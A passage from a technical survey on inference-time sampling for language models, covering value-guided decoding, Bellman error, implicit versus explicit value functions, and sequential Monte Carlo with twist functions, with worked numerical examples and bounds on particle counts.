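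Rohatgi and colleagues show that guidance can also fail with a much better estimate than a mask, which can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. In the three-letter example, they make $\hat V$ too high by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. The guided sampler still never writes a c, but it picks a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1/2.

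They prove that the total variation distance from the target grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$ until it approaches its maximum. This is because the bias raises the average number of a's by about $\varepsilon H/4$, while the standard deviation of that number is only $\sqrt{H}/2$, so counting the a's in a long enough string is enough to identify the sampler.

The proof gives only the rate of growth, but the example is simple enough to work out in full. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the sampler picks a with probability 0.545. The KL divergence of the target from the guided output is then

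$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5455} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4545} \approx 0.00415 \text{ nats per token.}$$

A program might try to remove the bias at the end by importance sampling from the guided sampler instead of the base model. It then needs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ guided strings.

| Horizon $H$ | KL of target from guided output (nats) | Total variation distance | Guided strings needed to correct the bias |
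|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.85 | 63 |
| 10,000 | 41.5 | 0.99999 | $10^{18}$ |

At 10,000 letters the log weight fluctuates by about 9 nats, so the last figure is accurate only to within a factor of several thousand. The guided sampler is unusable at this length despite that uncertainty, because at least half of the target's strings contain 5,000 a's or fewer, and the sampler produces each of those at most about $10^{-18}$ times as often as it should.

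The base model is 0.405 nats per token from the target, so guidance with the biased estimate still divides the exponent by about 98. Without guidance, a string of 10,000 letters would take about $10^{1761}$ draws. With guidance, the divergence still grows in proportion to $H$, so the number of draws still grows exponentially, but it takes strings about 98 times longer to reach the same number. That may be enough for short sequences. The problems that Fadeeva and colleagues tested take between 3 and 11 reasoning steps on average, so a bias of this size accumulates little.

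### An estimate that lags by one token

In the second failure, the estimate contains no arbitrary bias. The base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the score by $e$. The target therefore writes a 1 with probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$. Rohatgi and colleagues let the estimate lag by one token:

$$\hat V(y_{\le h}) = V^{\star}(y_{<h}).$$

This estimate is always within a factor of 2 of the true value, but it doesn't depend on the token being considered. It therefore gives 0 and 1 the same value, and the guided sampler reproduces the base model exactly. The target is 0.111 nats per token from the base model, so for a string of 100 tokens, weighting complete answers takes about 66,000 draws, the same as with no guidance.

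The lag matters because it can arise naturally in training. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the value at many positions depends on whether a certain count is odd or even (its parity). Neural networks have great difficulty learning parities by gradient descent. Other positions reveal the latest parity, so a trained estimate reflects a wrong choice only at the next such position.

The bracket task shows something similar with a trained language model. For one prefix, the guided sampler's first irreparable mistake most often came at the 4th, 5th, 6th or 8th of 17 positions. The average estimated value fell soon afterwards, too late to prevent the wrong bracket but well before the end of the sequence. A sampler can use this drop only if it can backtrack or replace a failing partial answer with another.

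Even when every output is correct, the output distribution can be far from the target. In another bracket experiment, the program used the true score at the last position and restarted whenever it got stuck, so it returned only valid completions. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the histogram of opening-bracket positions in these completions with the histogram under the target distribution. Across 12 difficult prefixes, the absolute differences between the two histograms summed to between 0.24 and 0.54.

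### Bellman error

Both failures enter the output through the ratio of $\hat V(y_{<h})$ to $\bar V(y_{<h})$. The Bellman error measures the worst such mismatch. It is the smallest $\varepsilon_B$ for which

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon_B} \le \frac{\hat V(y_{<h})}{\bar V(y_{<h})} \le 1 + \varepsilon_B$$

at every prefix. A program can check this condition at any given prefix without knowing $V^{\star}$, since it compares the estimate only with itself. In the example with the bias toward a, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 gives a Bellman error of 0.1. In the example with the lag it is 0.86. For a mask it is 999 if the legal tokens at some prefix have a combined probability of one in a thousand.

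Zhu and Lu prove that if $\hat V$ equals the true score on complete answers, the guided output is within total variation distance $2H\varepsilon_B$ of the target. Their proof compares the sampler's prefixes at each length with the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \hat V$, which is the target at full length. If prefixes were weighted by $\bar V$ instead of $\hat V$, adding a guided token would produce exactly the $\pi_{\text{ref}} \hat V$ distribution at the next length. The two weightings differ by a factor of at most $1 + \varepsilon_B$, so the resulting prefix distributions are at most $2\varepsilon_B$ apart. Extending two prefix distributions by the same random rule can't increase the distance between them, so each token adds at most $2\varepsilon_B$ to the sampler's existing distance from the $\pi_{\text{ref}} \hat V$ distribution.

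Zhu and Lu conclude from this that guidance is too weak to bring a meaningful improvement once the Bellman error exceeds $1/(2H)$. An upper bound can't establish that, and the three-letter example contradicts it. At 100 letters the threshold is 0.005 and the Bellman error is 20 times as large, yet guidance reduces the total variation distance from almost exactly 1 to 0.35.

In other cases, the total variation distance does grow about linearly with length, as the bound does. Suppose the first token commits the answer to one of two equally good topics. On the first topic, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.01 for every token still to come, and on the second it is exact. The Bellman error is only 0.01 (if the estimate for the empty prefix, which the sampler never uses, is set to the average of the estimates after the first token). The sampler picks the first topic 52.5% of the time with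 10 tokens to come and 73% of the time with 100, so the total variation distance rises from 0.025 to 0.23. All the errors accumulate in this single choice, whereas in the three-letter example they are spread over a hundred separate choices and partly masked by chance variation.

### Estimates that are exact for another score

If the Bellman error is zero, every factor in the error product is 1. The estimate is then the exact value function for the score it assigns to complete answers, and guidance samples exactly from the target that score defines. The only remaining error is the difference between that score and $\tau$, and it enters once instead of at every token.

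Rohatgi and colleagues call such estimates consistent and prove a tighter error bound for them. If $\hat V$ is within a factor $\kappa$ of $V^{\star}$ at every prefix, then, leaving aside errors from rejection sampling, the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln \kappa}$ for a consistent estimate and $H\sqrt{2 \ln \kappa}$ in general. With $\kappa = 1.2$, the consistent bound is 0.60 at any length, and computing the worst case directly lowers it to 0.09. The general bound for 100 tokens is 60, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

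An estimate fitted by regression has no particular reason to be consistent, but there is a way to build one that always is. Take a tuned model $\tilde\pi$ and define the estimate through its probabilities:

$$\hat V(y_{\le h}) = \hat V(y_{<h})\, \frac{\tilde\pi(y_h \mid y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})}.$$

The ratio of the tuned model's next-token probability to the base model's averages to 1 under the base model, because the tuned model's probabilities sum to 1. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024) calls estimates derived from differences between two such models' log-probabilities "implicit" value functions, and models trained directly to score prefixes "explicit" ones.

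Consistency alone does not guarantee accurate samples, however. Guidance with this estimate samples from $\tilde\pi$, and $\tilde\pi$ can be any next-token sampler. The three-letter sampler that picks a with probability 0.545 has an implicit value function with a Bellman error of zero. Its output is as biased as before, and the error now appears in $\kappa$. For a string of 100 b's, the implicit estimate is too low by a factor of about 14,000. So the guarantee applies only if training controls the tuned model's error over whole sequences, because small next-token errors in the same direction make $\kappa$ exponential in $H$. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that implicit value functions may be harder to learn.

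The experimental evidence is divided in a way that fits this. Rohatgi and colleagues cite *Integrated Value Guidance* as observing that implicit value functions seem to guide individual tokens better than explicit ones, and suggest that consistency explains this. *Merge and Guide* (2025), which balances several rewards at once, found that explicit value models often gave better results. In one of its comparisons, the tuned model had converged poorly, and the implicit value function inherited its flaws.

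Consistency also depends on which base model the program guides. The ratio averages to 1 only under the model in its denominator. If a program takes the ratio from one pair of models and uses it to guide a third, the average can differ from 1 at every token, and the error can again grow with length.

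## Resampling partial sequences: sequential Monte Carlo and twist functions

A program that guides a single answer cannot undo a bad token. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends many partial answers at once, drops those that turn out worse than expected and continues from copies of the rest. Statisticians developed it in the 1990s, and Golowich and colleagues list later uses from robot localization to diffusion models. In a language model, SMC can use the same value estimate $\hat V$ as token-level guidance. Guidance lets the mismatch between $\hat V$ and its average one token later, $\bar V$, distort the output, while SMC uses the mismatch to correct the mix of partial answers as they grow.

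### The algorithm

SMC replaces the single jump from base model to target with a series of intermediate targets, one for each length:

$$\pi_h(y_{\le h}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le h})\, \hat V(y_{\le h}).$$

A value estimate that defines such targets is called a twist function. Only its relative values among prefixes of the same length matter, so we can scale it for convenience to make $\hat V(\varnothing) = 1$. At full length the true score $\tau(y)$ replaces $\hat V(y)$, so the last target is $\pi^{\star}$ whatever the twists are. The optimal twists are the exact values $V^{\star}$, up to a constant factor, and they make every earlier target equal to the distribution of prefixes under $\pi^{\star}$.

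The program keeps $N$ partial answers, called particles, which all start empty. Zhao and colleagues' version then works as follows.

1. Draw a next token for every particle from a proposal distribution $q(\cdot \mid y_{<h})$, and append it.
2. Give each particle the incremental weight
$$w_h = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})}{q(y_h \mid y_{<h})} \cdot \frac{\hat V(y_{\le h})}{\hat V(y_{<h})}.$$
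3. Resample: draw $N$ particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights. A particle with a high weight tends to leave several copies, and one with a very low weight usually leaves none.
4. Return to step 1 until the answers are complete. At the last token, use $\tau(y)$ in place of $\hat V(y)$ and skip the resampling.
5. Return one complete answer, chosen with probability proportional to its last weight.

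The incremental weight is an importance weight for a single token. It divides the new prefix's unnormalized probability under $\pi_h$ by the probability that the program would produce that prefix if the particles followed $\pi_{h-1}$. A finite population only approximately follows $\pi_{h-1}$, and SMC's own error comes from this approximation.

In the three-letter example, suppose the program uses exact values and proposes letters from the base model. A particle gets a weight of 1.5 if it adds an a or a b, and zero if it adds a c. At each step, about a third of the particles get weight zero, and copies of the others replace them. With ten particles and 100 letters, the chance that all ten add a c at some step is about 0.2%. Otherwise the program returns a permitted string, and every permitted string is equally likely because the procedure treats a and b alike. The program generates 1,000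 letters, whereas whole-string rejection needs $4 \times 10^{17}$ strings. For some other targets, Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC with base-model proposals can need a number of particles that grows at least as $\sqrt{H}$, even when the values are exact.

### Choosing the proposal

The weights correct for the choice of proposal, so it doesn't change which distribution SMC targets, but it does change how much the weights vary. Two choices simplify the formula.

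| Proposal | Next-token probabilities | Incremental weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})$ | $\hat V(y_{\le h}) / \hat V(y_{<h})$ |
| Twist-induced | $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})\, \hat V(y_{\le h}) / \bar V(y_{<h})$ | $\bar V(y_{<h}) / \hat V(y_{<h})$ |

With the base model as the proposal, the first fraction in the weight is 1, so the weight is just the change in the twist. Sampling from the twist-induced proposal is token-level guidance. When its probabilities are substituted into the weight, everything that depends on the new token cancels. The remaining weight is the reciprocal of the factor by which guidance distorts the output at that token, so the product of the weights along an answer is exactly the correction that guided sampling lacks.

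Zhao and colleagues prove that the twist-induced proposal minimizes the variance of the one-step weight. This weight is fixed before the program draws the token, so the draw adds no variance. If the program proposes the last token with an approximate score $\hat V(y)$, it multiplies that step's weight by $\tau(y)/\hat V(y)$. If the twists are optimal and the proposal follows them exactly, all particles have equal weights at every step. With base-model proposals, even optimal twists leave unequal weights, such as the 1.5 and 0 above.

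An earlier paper, *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023), applies the same correction without training. It masks the tokens that would break a rule and weights each particle by the total probability of the remaining tokens. This is the twist-induced proposal for a twist of 1 on legal prefixes and 0 on all others. In one example, the model must continue the phrase "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. Plain masking allows the legal prefix "mortg" and then blocks the rest of the word. Under SMC, that particle gets a very small weight at the next token because the model puts nearly all of its probability on forbidden continuations, and resampling replaces the particle with copies of others.

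The correction comes only after a particle has reached a dead end, so it helps only if some other particle has avoided it. Lew and colleagues use information about the current token or a few tokens ahead. Zhao and colleagues instead train twist functions to predict the score of the finished answer, which can lower a particle's weight well before it reaches a dead end.

Proposals can also come from a source other than the twist function. Lew and colleagues suggest using a second prompt that describes the task in plain language. The prompted model's output would then mostly fit the task, and the importance weights would only have to correct for its mistakes.

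### What an unbiased estimate guarantees

SMC also produces an estimate of the normalizing constant $Z$, by multiplying the average weights of all the steps:

$$\hat Z = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_h^{(i)}.$$

The average of $\hat Z$ over many runs is exactly $Z$, for any number of particles and any positive twists. To see why, let $P_h$ be the product of the average weights up to step $h$, and let $S_h(y_{\le h})$ be the share of the total weight at that step that belongs to particles with the prefix $y_{\le h}$. The claim is that

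$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_h\, S_h(y_{\le h})\big] = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le h})\, \hat V(y_{\le h}).$$

Suppose this holds at step $h-1$. A new particle copies the prefix $y_{<h}$ with probability equal to that prefix's share, adds $y_h$ with probability $q(y_h \mid y_{<h})$ and gets the weight $w_h$. The expectation at step $h$ is therefore the expectation at step $h-1$ multiplied by $q\,w_h$. Both $q$ and the old twist $\hat V(y_{<h})$ cancel, leaving the right-hand side of the claim. At the last step the true score replaces the twist, so summing over all answers gives $Z$. The twists must be positive wherever the target is, because a twist of zero permanently removes a prefix.

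An unbiased $\hat Z$ guarantees little about any single run. With one particle, resampling has no effect, so the program returns an ordinary guided answer with all its errors, even though $\hat Z$ is still unbiased. When the twists are poor, $\hat Z$ is usually far too small, and a few rare runs with enormous values bring its average up to $Z$.

The guarantee also does not cover the answer that the program returns. The product of $\hat Z$ and the weight shares has the right average, but the program picks its answer using the shares alone. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) states that the KL divergence of the output from the target is at most a finite constant divided by $N$. The output's distribution therefore approaches the target as the number of particles $N$ grows, but the constant may be extremely large for a long answer with poor twists.

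The logarithm of $\hat Z$ is more informative. By Jensen's inequality its average is at most $\log Z$, and Zhao and colleagues show that the shortfall is an upper bound on the KL divergence of the program's output from the target. For a given target, a higher average $\log \hat Z$ therefore means a tighter bound, even when $Z$ is unknown, though the divergence itself may not be smaller. Lew and colleagues used this average to compare two proposals for the same target, in which a continuation must be likely under both of two prompts. They averaged $\log \hat Z$ over ten runs for several numbers of particles. A proposal that combined both prompts' next-token probabilities gave a higher average than one that drew from the first prompt and used the second only for weighting.

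Measuring the shortfall also requires an upper bound on $\log Z$. Zhao and colleagues obtain one by including one exact sample from the target among the particles and keeping it through every resampling. Golowich and colleagues point out that the two bounds are close only if SMC is already accurate, so a wide gap leaves it unclear how far the output is from the target.

### When to resample

Resampling removes particles at random as well as by merit. If all weights are equal, $N$ independent draws with replacement still leave out about 37% of the particles. A program can therefore wait until the weights have become uneven. In the meantime it multiplies each particle's incremental weights together into a running weight $W_i$. The usual measure of unevenness is the effective sample size,

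$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i W_i\big)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

which is $N$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. It is roughly $N$ divided by one plus the relative variance of the weights, meaning their variance divided by the square of their mean. Statisticians call the state in which a few particles carry nearly all the weight weight degeneracy.

In adaptive resampling, a common rule is to resample when the effective sample size falls below $N/2$. *Graphical model inference* (2019) shows that the estimate of $Z$ remains unbiased under such a rule. *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (2015) cites a proof that, if the effective sample size never drops below a fraction $\zeta$ of $N$, the error bounds match those of $\zeta N$ particles without adaptation. But its own bound on $\hat Z$ requires a stricter measure, one over the largest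 particle's share of the weight.

The program can also make resampling less random. Stratified resampling divides the interval from 0 to 1 into $N$ equal parts and draws one random number from each, instead of drawing all $N$ from the whole interval. Systematic resampling uses the same random offset in every part, so a particle that should leave 1.1 copies on average leaves either one or two. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* notes that both methods are widely used, but that systematic resampling can fail to converge for some orderings of the particles.

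Lew and colleagues avoid duplicates. They extend each particle in $K$ different ways and cut the larger population back to $N$ without replacement, adjusting the weights to keep $\hat Z$ unbiased. The procedure resembles beam search, a standard method that keeps the most probable partial answers, and takes about as much computation. But beam search looks for the single most probable answer. In the example about the Fed, a wide beam finished the sentence with the one word "no", because that ending, though improbable, is more probable than any particular long ending.

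### Variances that add instead of multiplying

The benefit of resampling is easy to calculate in the example from Rohatgi and colleagues in which the value estimate is 20% too high after every a. The guided sampler picks a with probability 0.545 instead of 0.5. With the twist-induced proposal, a particle whose latest letter is an a has a weight of $1.1/1.2 = 0.917$ at the next step, and one whose latest letter is a b has a weight of 1.1. (The constants that change with length cancel.) The weights restore the balance, since $0.545 \times 0.917$ and $0.455 \times 1.1$ are both 0.5. They have a mean of 1 and a variance of

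$$0.545 \times 0.917^2 + 0.455 \times 1.1^2 - 1 \approx 0.0083.$$

Without resampling, each string carries the product of all its weights. The letters are independent, so the average squares multiply, and after $H$ letters the average squared weight is $1.0083^H$. At 10,000 letters this is $e^{83}$, or about $10^{36}$. Averaging over $N$ strings divides the variance by $N$, which makes no practical difference to a number of this size. (The number of strings needed for sampling is closer to $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$, the $10^{18}$ of the previous section, but that is equally out of reach.)

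With resampling at every step, the program averages the weights over the particles before it multiplies. Each step's average has a variance of only $0.0083/N$, and the relative variance of the product is

$$\left(1 + \frac{0.0083}{N}\right)^{H} - 1 \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{0.0083\,H}{N}\right) - 1,$$

which is $\exp(83/N) - 1$ at 10,000 letters. The horizon is still in the exponent, but so is the number of particles, in the denominator. If $N$ grows in proportion to $H$, the variance stays constant and the number of letters that the program generates grows as $H^2$.

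| Horizon $H$ | Relative variance of $\hat Z$ with 830 strings, no resampling | The same with resampling at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | $10^{33}$ | 0.11 |

Resampling makes little difference for short strings. At 10,000 letters, with 830 particles, the average of $\log \hat Z$ is within 0.05 nats of $\log Z$, so the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at most 0.16. For a single guided string, that distance is 0.99999.

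Resampling also makes the estimate that lags one token behind useful as a twist, although it was useless as a guide. The weight at each step compares the estimates for two successive prefixes, so it reflects whether the previous token was a good one. The weights are 1.46 after a 1 and 0.54 after a 0, with a variance of 0.21. For strings of 100 tokens, about 200 particles bring the relative variance of $\hat Z$ near 0.11, whereas weighting complete answers takes about 66,000 draws.

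The formula $\exp(83/N) - 1$ depends on special features of the example. Each weight depends only on the latest letter, and the program draws that letter with the same probabilities whatever came before, so the average weights of different steps are independent even though the particles share ancestors. The formula also depends on the order of operations. The twist-induced weight is known before the next letter is drawn, so the program can resample the prefixes first and then draw a fresh letter for each copy. If it draws the letter first and then copies prefix and letter together, as in the list of steps above, duplicates have the same letter at the next weighting and the variance per step roughly doubles.

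The calculation no longer applies when an early choice affects the weights for a long time. In the previous section's example of two equally good topics, the estimate for the first topic was too high by a factor of 1.01 for every token still to come. With 1,000 tokens to come, the guided sampler starts on the second topic about once in 21,000 attempts. In 96% of runs with 830 particles, none starts on the second topic, and resampling can't introduce a topic that no particle has. If the population had contained both topics, the weights would have slowly corrected the balance, by about 1% per token. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* illustrates the general effect with a Gaussian time-series model, using 20 particles over 100 steps. When the observations depended more on the distant past, the estimates of $\log Z$ were more spread out and fell further below the true value.

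In a shorter test with the same kind of model and ten particles, resampling helped more as the sequences grew. After 10 steps, the samples' average unnormalized log-probability per step was −2.47 with resampling and −2.76 without it. After 40 steps, it was −2.77 with resampling and −9.86 without it.

Golowich and colleagues found a similar ranking when they tried to turn a language model's output under one prompt into its output under another. They used 50 combinations of prompts and deliberately misleading value estimates, whose errors shrank to zero by the end of the answer. With 2 to 128 particles, SMC had a consistently smaller sampling error than best-of-$N$ and than importance sampling with the same estimates but no resampling. Their error measure compares average token log-probabilities under the two prompts, so it could miss a loss of variety.

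SMC loses variety within a run because resampling makes the surviving particles descend from fewer and fewer ancestors. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* calls this path degeneracy. If the program resamples 830 particles with independent draws at every letter, all of them typically share an ancestor about 1,660 letters back, so in the 10,000-letter example the final strings are identical for roughly their first 8,300 letters. Any one of them is a good sample, but together they are far from equivalent to 830 independent samples.

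Adaptive resampling reduces this problem. The effective sample size takes about 84 letters to fall to half of $N$, so the program resamples about 119 times instead of 10,000. The relative variance of $\hat Z$ rises from 0.11 to about 0.16, but two randomly chosen final strings descend from the same first letter only about a quarter of the time.

### Twists that keep the weights equal

Resampling can correct the population only if the weights differ before the last step. If the twist is 1 for every incomplete prefix, the twist-induced proposal is the base model, and every weight is 1 until the last step, when it becomes the true score $\tau(y)$. An adaptive program therefore never resamples. It draws $N$ complete answers from the base model and picks one in proportion to its score, which is one-shot importance sampling and needs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ particles. A program that resamples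 at every step does worse, because it discards partial answers at random.

The effective sample size does not reveal this in advance, because it stays at $N$ until the last token and then collapses. Equal weights can mean that all particles are equally good or that the twist does not distinguish good particles from bad ones. In the three-letter example with 100 letters, a million particles and a constant twist, only about one run in $4 \times 10^{11}$ produces any permitted string. $\hat Z$ is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ times too large in that run and zero in all the others, so the estimate is still unbiased over runs, consistent with the theorem.

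A twist can guide the choice of tokens well and still keep the weights equal. For example, the implicit value function of the sampler that picks a with probability 0.545 has zero Bellman error, so all weights are 1 until the true score enters at the end. SMC then amounts to importance sampling from the guided sampler and needs about $10^{18}$ particles for strings of 10,000 letters. The original estimate, which is 20% too high after an a, proposes letters with exactly the same probabilities, but 830 particles are enough.

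The two twists differ by a factor that depends only on earlier letters. This factor cancels when the program chooses the next token, but it changes the intermediate targets and therefore which particles survive. Zhao and colleagues prove that a twist can yield perfect next-token probabilities and still define the wrong intermediate targets. In their experiments, resampling with twists trained only to propose good tokens sometimes gave a worse bound on $\log Z$ than not resampling.

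## How accurate the value estimates must be for polynomial cost

In the worked examples so far, which were simple enough to solve by hand, resampling kept the cost of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) manageable even though the value estimates were wrong. Two papers from early 2026 prove bounds for arbitrary language models and estimates. Golowich and colleagues show that a number of particles proportional to $H^2$ is enough even when the estimate is wrong by a constant factor. Zhu and Lu obtain a polynomial number in their main theorem only if the error is about $1/H$ or smaller. These results are compatible because the two papers measure the error of an estimate differently.

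### A bound based on average accuracy

Let $\pi^{\star}_h$ be the distribution of the first $h$ tokens of an answer from the target, and let $\pi_h$ be the intermediate target that $\hat V$ defines at that length. Golowich and colleagues consider SMC with $N$ particles, base-model proposals and resampling at every step. They prove that the distribution of the returned answer is within total variation distance

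$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{tok}}}{N}}\left(H + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^{\star}_h \,\|\, \pi_h)}\right)$$

of the target. The token-level coverage $C_{\text{tok}}$, the largest factor by which one token can raise the true value, matters because the base model may rarely propose the tokens that the target favors. The term $H$ comes from the randomness of $H$ rounds of sampling and remains even if the estimate is exact. Errors in the estimate enter only through the sum.

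Each term of the sum contains a chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the probability ratio between the two distributions. The same divergence bounds the error of ordinary importance sampling, which estimates the probability of an event under $p$ from $N$ weighted draws from $q$. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) shows that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most $(1 + \chi^2(p\,\|\,q))/N$. In SMC, $\pi_h$ corresponds to $q$ at every length, and the target's distribution over prefixes corresponds to $p$.

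The divergence has a simple expression in terms of values:

$$1 + \chi^2(\pi^{\star}_h \,\|\, \pi_h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}\!\left[\frac{\hat V(y_{\le h})}{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}\right] \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}\!\left[\frac{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{\hat V(y_{\le h})}\right].$$

Overestimates increase the first average and underestimates the second. (If $\hat V$ is positive at prefixes with no acceptable completion, the first average becomes the base model's average of $\hat V$ divided by $Z$.)

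Suppose $\hat V$ is within a factor $\kappa$ (the uniform value error) of $V^{\star}$ at every prefix. Then the square root of the divergence is at most $(\kappa - 1/\kappa)/2$, which is 0.18 for $\kappa = 1.2$ and about 5 for $\kappa = 10$. So even a tenfold error multiplies the expression in parentheses by at most 6, and the number of particles by at most 36, at any length.

An estimate with no information, by contrast, can leave the bound exponential. In the three-letter example, a constant twist makes $1 + \chi^2$ equal to $1.5^h$ after $h$ letters. For strings of 100 letters and an error of 0.1, the bound is then about $10^{21}$ particles, more than the $4 \times 10^{17}$ draws that whole-string rejection needs. The theorem therefore avoids exponential cost only when the estimate is good enough to keep the chi-squared divergences small.

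### Why errors add up instead of multiplying

SMC selects its answer using only each candidate's share of the total weight, which would be exact if its estimate $\hat Z$ always equaled $Z$. Golowich and colleagues show that the total variation distance between SMC's output distribution and the target is at most $\mathbb{E}|\hat Z - Z|/(2Z)$.

The proof bounds this difference by tracking a forecast of $\hat Z$ during the run. After $h$ steps, the forecast is the product of the average weights so far, multiplied by the weighted average of $V^{\star}/\hat V$ over the current particles. It starts at $Z$, and it ends at $\hat Z$ because the true score replaces the estimate for complete answers. The forecast is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

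Each step changes the forecast because the program replaces an average over all possible new particles with an average over the $N$ it happens to draw. The expected size of the change, relative to $Z$, is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{tok}}\,\big(1+\chi^2(\pi^{\star}_{h-1}\,\|\,\pi_{h-1})\big)}{N}}.$$

Summing these sizes over $H$ steps and using $\sqrt{1+x} \le 1 + \sqrt{x}$ gives the theorem. An error at an early prefix adds to the sum when the program resamples that prefix, but it doesn't multiply the errors at later prefixes, because the proof compares $\hat V$ with the true value separately at each step.

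### What the bound gives for exact values

In the three-letter example with exact values, $C_{\text{tok}}$ is 1.5 and all the divergences are zero. For $H = 100$ and an error of 0.1, the bound gives $1.5 \times (100/0.1)^2$, or 1.5 million particles. This is far fewer than the $4 \times 10^{17}$ strings that whole-string rejection needs. But it is far more than the example requires, since a single guided string is an exact sample and ten SMC particles give a nearly exact one.

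Most of the excess comes from the proof. The classical formula for the variance of $\hat Z$, which *A forward-only scheme for online learning of proposal distributions in particle filters* (2026) writes as a sum of chi-squared divergences, shows how much. For large $N$ the relative variance is about

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \chi^2\big(\pi^{\star}_h \,\|\, \text{prefixes proposed at step } h\big).$$

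Each divergence in this sum is 0.5 in the three-letter example, so the relative variance is about $50/N$, and 1,250 particles reduce the error bound to 0.1. The figure of 1.5 million is 1,200 times larger. A factor of 4 comes from the ½ in the proof, which the theorem omits for simplicity, and a factor of 3 comes from using the average squared weight, 1.5, instead of its variance, 0.5. The remaining factor of 100 arises because the proof adds the sizes of the 100 changes as if they were all in the same direction, while the variance formula accounts for their partial cancellation.

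Golowich and colleagues give up this cancellation because the classical formula leaves out terms of order $1/N^2$, which can be exponentially large in $H$. In their example, every answer has a score of 1, and one opening has a base probability of $2^{-50}$. For answers with that opening, the estimate doubles at each of the first 50 tokens and halves at each of the next 50. The estimate is exact everywhere else.

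Halfway through, the estimate for the rare opening is $10^{15}$ times too high, yet no chi-squared divergence exceeds 2. The running estimate of the normalizing constant then has a variance of about $10^{15}/N$, so a proof that relied on small variance would need about $10^{15}$ particles. This error does little harm because the program almost never draws the opening. The proof therefore uses the average absolute error, which such rare events barely affect.

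### Rare but very large errors

Underestimates can also break the chi-squared bound. If $\hat V$ is zero at any prefix that the target can produce, the divergence is infinite, however improbable the prefix. A second theorem by Golowich and colleagues treats such prefixes as a chance of failure. For any threshold $M \ge 1$, the total variation distance is at most

$$H\sqrt{\frac{M\, C_{\text{tok}}}{N}} + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Pr_{\pi^{\star}}\!\left(\frac{\pi^{\star}_h(y_{\le h})}{\pi_h(y_{\le h})} \ge M\right).$$

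Suppose that at every length, one in a million of the target's prefixes has an estimate $10^{12}$ times too low, and the other estimates are exact. Each divergence is then about a million. With $C_{\text{tok}} = 1.5$, 100 tokens and an error of 0.1, the chi-squared bound gives about $1.5 \times 10^{12}$ particles. With $M = 2$, the new bound gives 3 million particles, because the second sum adds only 0.0001 to the error.

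At a fixed $M$, using more particles does not reduce that second sum. The sum also adds up the chances of failure at every length, so if 1% of the target's prefixes are badly underestimated at each of 100 lengths, it is about 1 and the bound is useless, even if those prefixes come from the same 1% of answers each time.

A more general version relaxes the token-level coverage in the same way. In the earlier example, bad openings raised the token-level coverage to 1,000, but only about one target answer in a thousand opens badly. The general version therefore replaces the 1,000 with 2 and adds 0.001 to the error. Real language models need this relaxation because their worst-case coverage is very large.

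### Restarting to reach high accuracy

With either bound, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 takes up to 10,000 times as many particles. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by placing SMC inside a rejection loop, which requires a known bound $\kappa$ on the uniform value error. Since $\hat V(\varnothing)$ is then within a factor $\kappa$ of $Z$, $B = 2\kappa \hat V(\varnothing)$ is at least $2Z$. After each SMC run, the loop returns the run's answer with probability $\hat Z/B$, capped at 1, and otherwise starts over.

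The loop corrects the flaw that the proof above had to bound. The probability that a run produces the answer $y$ and the program accepts it is the average of $\hat Z/B$ times $y$'s share of the weight. This average equals $Z\,\pi^{\star}(y)/B$, which is exactly proportional to the target, except for runs in which $\hat Z$ exceeds $B$ and the cap takes effect. Those runs overestimate $Z$ by at least a factor of two, and with enough particles their probability is exponentially small.

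Up to constant factors, the theorem requires $H \kappa^4 C_{\text{tok}}^2 \log(\kappa H/\delta)$ particles and $\kappa^2 \log(1/\delta)$ runs for an error of $\delta$. With $\kappa = 1.2$ and 100 tokens, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about 1.7 times as many particles and three times as many runs. This guarantee depends on a worst-case condition, so a single badly misjudged prefix makes $\kappa$ large. If the designer sets $\kappa$ too low, the proof no longer applies.

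### Using rejection to exploit a nearly exact estimate

The term $H$ makes the basic bound looser than necessary when the value estimates are good. The proof is only partly responsible, because SMC with base-model proposals can need more than one particle even with exact values. SMC divides each particle's weight by the population's total weight, so a particle's chance of survival depends on the random weights of the others, which slightly biases the choice of tokens.

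*SMC with rejection sampling*, also from Golowich and colleagues, removes the interference. To build the population at length $h$, the program picks a random particle of length $h-1$, extends it with a token from the base model, and accepts the result with probability

$$\frac{\hat V(y_{\le h})}{\eta\,\hat V(y_{<h})},$$

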